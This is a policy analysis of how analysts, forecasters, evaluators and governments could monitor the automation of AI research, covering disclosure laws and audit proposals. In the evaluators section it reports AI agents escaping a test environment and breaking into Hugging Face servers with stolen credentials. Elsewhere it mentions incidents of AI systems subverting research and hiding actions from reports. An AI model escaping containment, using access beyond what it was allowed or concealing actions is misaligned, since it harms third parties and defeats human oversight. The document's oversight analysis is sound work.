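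Tests of ability are leading indicators and could give an earlier signal. METR estimates the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. Chan and colleagues note that this length used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, by mid-2028 AI systems would be able to do research projects that take people several months. Trends like this often change, and the ability to finish a project is only weak evidence of the ability to choose the right one. Still, the trend gives a rough date for when one of the main obstacles to full automation might disappear, and outsiders can update that date with each new public model.

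Outsiders can also track how close the loop is to sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 9% productivity gain per index point, below the 15% the loop needs. They base this on Anthropic staff reporting in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, and on the roughly 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained since coding agents appeared. A gain of 15% per point would have made staff about nine times as productive over those 16 points. Self-reports are weak evidence, but companies could publish both numbers with every major model.

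None of this shows when the last step will happen. In August 2025, before most of the recent acceleration, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8%. Those odds are far too low to predict a particular quarter but high enough to justify preparation. Work on safeguards that take a year to build, such as security that can protect a company's models from foreign intelligence services, would have to start on evidence from before full automation, since an alarm afterward could easily come too late.

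## Who is placed to do the monitoring?

Four groups outside the AI companies could collect the evidence for an early warning: independent analysts, forecasters, evaluators whom a company lets in, and governments. They differ in what they can see, how quickly they see it and what might mislead them.

### Analysts who need no permission

Epoch AI can estimate a data center's computing power from satellite images without the owner's consent. It publishes its estimates, so governments and rival companies can see them at the same time.

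Analysts are limited by the information they can get. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures related to research automation, and they say outsiders could feasibly start by using public sources to track two of them, the number of researchers at each company and how it divides its computing. Neither is strong evidence of automation by itself.

Analysts also tend to study whatever leaves a public trace, and in 2026 they therefore missed much of what was happening in unreleased models.

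Benchmarks, the analysts' other main tool, become less useful over time. According to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI systems often saturate the leading ones within two years, and test questions leak into training data. It recommends tests that change every month and question sets that evaluators keep under strict control, funded by public and philanthropic money and run outside the leading laboratories. Independent groups could run such tests on public models without any company's help.

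### Forecasters

Forecasters rely on others to collect evidence, which they turn into probabilities. On a platform such as Metaculus, which gathers and scores predictions, they can do this within hours of a news story. They can also weigh different kinds of evidence against each other, such as a sentence in a stock-market filing and a satellite image, which no formula does well.

Their estimates have been unstable, though. RAND compares two large surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart. The median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Asking about the same event in different words can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Forecasts on Metaculus have also shortened, from about 50 years away to about five. The dates have all moved earlier, which may be informative,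 but estimates that change this much are little help in judging a particular quarter.

Experts and superforecasters have both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and their forecasts of research automation can't be scored yet. Suppose one forecaster gives an 8% chance of full automation every quarter, another gives 1%, and two years pass without it. The first forecaster's estimates implied a 51% chance of that outcome, and the second's implied 92%. The result favours the second forecaster by odds of only about 1.8 to 1, which is weak evidence about which of them is better.

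Intermediate questions would produce a track record sooner. RAND suggests that planners should reconsider if, for example, AI completes software projects that take several weeks or substantially automates more than half of AI research. A platform could ask forecasters about both, but somebody has to publish the answer. A question about how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads can be settled only while Anthropic keeps releasing the figure. Published forecasts still differ by years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites a simple METR model in which AI automates over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, several years after Clark expects research with no human involvement.

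RAND also explains why officials tend to ignore forecasts. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any decision would change that. A more useful forecast would give the chance of a serious accident at a company by 2028 if it admits auditors, and the chance if it doesn't.

### Evaluators with inside access

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and produced the best available evidence on the speed-up, because its evaluators could interview staff and study data on unreleased models. Evaluators can work faster when the question is narrower. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

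Evaluators can examine a company only with its consent, which affects which companies they see. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of companies with little automation would let evaluators in, but only 30% of companies that had just automated their research would. A company that had just automated its research would then be 1.75 times as likely to refuse, so a refusal would raise an 8% estimate that a company had done so to about 13%. In this example, a refusal is only a weak warning sign, and evaluators would be half as likely to get into the companies that matter most.

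OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, raised doubts about how secure such access is even after a company has agreed to it. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

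Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on October 8, the three researchers denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press or any foul play in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

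OpenAI says an investigation found breaches of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune, which published Forlini's article, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not disclosed the specific reasons.

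Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling what its staff send to an outside body, and both accounts of Korbak's case could be partly accurate if he and his managers understood the rules differently. The effect on monitoring may be similar either way. Anyone at OpenAI who deals with evaluators now knows that a colleague in that role lost his job, and may well ask a lawyer before answering their next question. OpenAI kept publishing data on its own research after the dismissals, but it chose which data to release.

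### Governments

Only governments can compel companies to provide information, though so far they have mostly asked for it. The main US body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works with companies through voluntary technical partnerships. Toner and colleagues note that if those partnerships failed, the government could use existing powers such as the Defense Production Act to require companies to share information privately.

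CAISI would need to be much bigger to do the job. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year, based on an earlier proposal for 184 staff. Anthropic was spending more than that each day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. IFP cares more about CAISI's position than its size. It wants the agency to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place staff inside the leading companies, where they could follow major research projects and the use of unreleased models.

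Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and, like Anthropic, has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's but less serious. It can see what a model does in its own tests, but it relies on companies to tell it how they use the same models in their own research.

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act also requires developers to disclose some information about the computing used in training. But Toner and colleagues warn that the Act may not cover a company's internal use of a model outside the EU, where OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research.

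None of these bodies can send an auditor to a Chinese laboratory. Intelligence agencies may be the only outside observers who can see the research at most Chinese developers. IFP wants the US agencies to collect intelligence on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, lead researchers, laboratories' computer systems and chip companies. Analysts would work in one joint organisation with access to the raw reports, and the agencies would hire private AI specialists to help interpret them.

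The monitoring would use indications-and-warning analysis, a method from military intelligence in which analysts list the steps that would come before an attack and then watch for them. For AI, the list might include a laboratory moving most of its chips from serving customers to internal work, or its senior researchers no longer choosing the experiments. An intercepted message could reveal that researchers had stopped choosing the experiments, but a satellite image could not. IFP also wants agencies to develop ways to monitor AI computing without another country's cooperation, and it wants the office that runs export controls to track where American chips are sold.

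The agencies' false alarm over Iraq and their miss over India are reasons to expect only modest results from them. They also have biases. An agency that has spent years looking for a foreign threat may find one in ambiguous evidence, and a government that wants its companies to win a race may not want to hear that they are moving dangerously fast. Because of secrecy, a warning could also reach a president and nobody else.

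| Group | What it can see | How fast | What may bias it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent analysts | Buildings, spending, job adverts, public models | Days for adverts and test scores; months for accounts | Attention to what is public, so unreleased models go unseen |
| Forecasters | Whatever the other groups publish | Hours or days | Shared sources and no past cases to learn from |
| Evaluators with inside access | Staff, internal data and unreleased models, as far as the company allows | About one to three months | Dependence on the company's goodwill |
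| Governments | Confidential reports, their own tests, foreign intelligence | Days if companies volunteer information; years if it takes a new law | National rivalry, politics and secrecy |

### Who should collect what

Chan, Padarath and colleagues divide the work according to who already holds the data and how much sharing it would hurt a company. Companies would record nearly everything, governments would receive the sensitive figures in confidence, and third parties such as nonprofit research groups would make estimates from public sources. The table gives their ratings for five of the measures.

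| Measure | Who receives or estimates it | How feasible it is to collect | How sensitive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Third parties estimate it | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Division of computing among uses | Governments receive it in confidence; third parties estimate it | Moderate to high | High |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Governments receive it in confidence | High | Moderate |
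| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Governments receive reports in confidence | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Governments receive it in confidence | Low to moderate | High |

The last row may matter most, because the final step towards full automation would probably be AI taking over the judgement of senior researchers. A company would attach a short survey to the approval of each major decision, such as launching a large training run or dividing chips among teams. Staff would report whether AI drew up the options and whether people adopted its recommendation without significant changes. They might understate AI's part to protect their reputations.

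These answers would also help with a problem raised in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). In 2024 an international group of scientists suggested that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance, but the paper found it unclear what would make such approval meaningful. If managers at a company had accepted 98 of the last 100 AI recommendations unchanged, an official could reasonably suspect that their approval had become a formality.

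Incident reports would need to be filtered. Each would describe what the AI system tried to do, which task it was working on, how the company noticed and how much harm it did or could have done. Olson (2026) mentions in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. At 15 minutes each, 30,000 reports would take four officials about a year to read once. The reports would also omit any actions that a system successfully hid.

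Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments might collect some figures as industry-wide totals, which protects companies but makes the figures less informative. Suppose five companies of equal size each use 10% of their computing to run AI researchers, and one of them jumps to 40%. The industry average rises to 16%, so an official can see that something has changed but not at which company. With only two or three companies in the total, each could also subtract its own figure and learn a good deal about its rivals. A government would do better to collect each company's figures and publish only the total.

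Chan, Padarath and colleagues want outside organisations to corroborate company results and to run staff surveys themselves with a standard method, which might avoid the flaws METR found in Anthropic's survey. Third parties could also write software that sorts researchers' working time into categories such as writing code and reviewing AI output, though staff would have to accept the intrusion. A steady shift from writing code to reviewing AI output at several companies would be strong evidence of automation, provided they all used the same categories.

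### What the law already requires

The law requires developers to give governments very little of this information. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to publish frameworks for managing serious risks, including risks from models they use only internally. According to IFP, neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research, and neither would have required OpenAI to reveal the Hugging Face break-in. Most whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, but SB 53 also protects some employees who report work they reasonably believe creates a catastrophic danger, which could include automated research.

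The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would go further. It would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with requirements that vary by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Developers would have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved. Officials would learn what a company thinks of the danger, but not how much of its research AI does. A company that judged the danger to be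 low could file a short, reassuring summary while its automation rose quickly.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, comes closest to naming AI research automation directly. It would require a report on an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Read literally, "unprompted" could exclude the ordinary case, in which a researcher asks an AI agent to run the experiments. Anthropic's figure of 26% describes work that people gave to Claude, so the rise from 1% might not have triggered a report.

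| Law or bill | Status | What it would reveal about automation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Law | How a developer plans to manage risks from internal use, and some employees' warnings |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law | How a developer plans to manage risks from internal use |
| AI Act (European Union) | Law | Some data on training computing; perhaps nothing about internal use outside the EU |
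| FRONTIER Act | House bill; no floor vote by mid-September 2026 | Companies' own assessments of risk from internal use, and serious incidents |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill introduced in June 2026 | That an internal model can speed up or automate AI research, if it shows this unprompted |

Both bills faced a crowded calendar. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in late August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, expected no vote on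 regulation soon. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee was still at the stage of publishing principles, including a federal role in testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Federal action could also reduce what outsiders learn. In June, a bipartisan House proposal would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft from September would also override them and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress replaced SB 53 with a law that had no whistleblower protection, outsiders could lose one of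 the few sources of information that don't depend on the company's cooperation. A separate bill from 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would provide that protection.

### Two proposals for disclosure

On September 28, 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues called on governments to require companies to report four things: how far they have automated their research, how fast their AI is improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether and how AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. They also want auditors embedded in the companies. Outsiders put most of their effort into inferring the first three from job adverts and electric power data.

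Embedded auditors would reduce guesswork and save time. Because they would already know the company, they might finish investigating an alarm in two weeks instead of eleven. In the paper's central projection, the confirmed warning would then arrive when progress was between three and four times as fast as at the start, rather than about six times.

The proposal is unusual for its signatories, who, Olson points out, include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Turing Award winners such as Geoffrey Hinton. People whose companies would have to comply have less reason to exaggerate the need. They still have an interest in the proposal, because a company that already publishes its figures gains if its rivals have to do the same. Their signatures also don't bind their employers. Within days of the paper's release, the press reported that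 OpenAI had dismissed the employee who dealt with METR, and in their letter, the dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its existing commitment to embed outside auditors.

IFP, writing in August, agrees on most of the information outsiders need but not on how to get it. It started from a July letter in which over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP wants companies to publish their automation figures voluntarily, under pressure from their own employees. It would reserve legal requirements for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection, and the documents that set out how a model should behave. It also proposes that CAISI draw up thresholds for automated research in advance, with agreed responses if a company crosses them.

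IFP argues that voluntary disclosure can work, noting that OpenAI published the design and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020 and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. That precedent is weaker now because many leading developers have become more secretive as the commercial stakes have risen. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish again, which supports IFP's argument, but a government cannot get comparable figures from two companies that each choose their own measures.

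### The case against mandates

The best argument against legal requirements is that companies already tell governments useful things informally. Toner and colleagues report that some CSET workshop participants with government experience praised the leading companies for this. Once a law defines what a company must disclose, the company's lawyers gain more say over everything it shares, and an engineer who used to answer an official's question by phone may have to send a reviewed document instead. Officials could lose the informal explanations they need to make sense of a number. Toner and colleagues would therefore use softer methods where possible, such as informal requests and invited testimony. The workshop's participants generally favoured more transparency but disagreed about how much of it should be mandatory.

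A fixed list of measures would also go out of date. A law from early 2025 might have required companies to report the share of code that AI writes, the obvious measure at the time. By mid-2026 that share had little room left to rise at Anthropic, while the share of research that Claude led was still climbing fast. Companies would still have had to report the share of code. Chan, Padarath and colleagues accept that any set of measures will need updating, and warn that companies may define the same category differently.

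Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate information about how a company divides its computing as highly sensitive, because it shows competitors how large the company's resources are and how productively it uses them. IFP thinks the concern is manageable, because the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the industry's general technical facts already, and because the public interest in how far each company has automated its research outweighs the commercial harm. But a large government database of such figures would attract foreign spies. Toner and colleagues suggest giving the government detailed reports and the public general ones.

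The objection about outdated measures is the easiest to meet, because Congress could create the duty to report and let CAISI revise the list of measures every year. Secrecy is a reason to limit who receives the figures, and keeping the list short limits the damage from a leak. Losing informal sharing is a real drawback, but that sharing is fragile. A company can stop answering whenever it likes, and it has the most reason to stop when the answer is alarming. To its credit, OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in without a law requiring it to, but nobody knows how many incidents companies have kept to themselves.

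### An arrangement that fits the evidence

In 2026, METR learned more inside Anthropic than outsiders did from spending, hiring and electricity use, which suggests that access should take priority over more external indicators. If a government could pass only one measure, it should probably give independent evaluators a right of entry that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, and a right to say publicly when a company has withheld something important, as METR already could at Anthropic.

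The next priority would be a short confidential report every quarter on how companies divide their computing, the capital share and AI's role in high-stakes decisions, with serious incidents reported within days. RAND argues that annual assessments would be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s, and companies may not be able to prepare careful figures more often than quarterly. CAISI is the natural recipient in the United States, though it would need the money and staff first.

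Independent analysts should keep working in public even if governments get better data. They are the only group that neither a company nor a government can easily silence, and their estimates give officials a rough check on what companies report. If a company said that 10% of its computing went to internal AI agents, but its chip stock had doubled and its sales had not grown, an auditor would know to ask how the new chips were being used. External indicators would then be the first stage of a two-stage alarm, and the evaluators would be the second. Forecasters can then estimate a probability from the combined evidence. Preferably, several would work separately and publish the scores of their past forecasts.

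Foreign companies have to remain a separate case, in which intelligence agencies do the work of both analysts and evaluators and the findings are much less certain. This gap also makes monitoring harder at home, because domestic companies will resist rules that their Chinese rivals escape.

Even if Congress passes no law, companies could set up part of this by contract. An agreement could let an evaluator return within days of an alarm, and it could name several employees as contacts so that the evaluator would still have someone to reach if one were dismissed.
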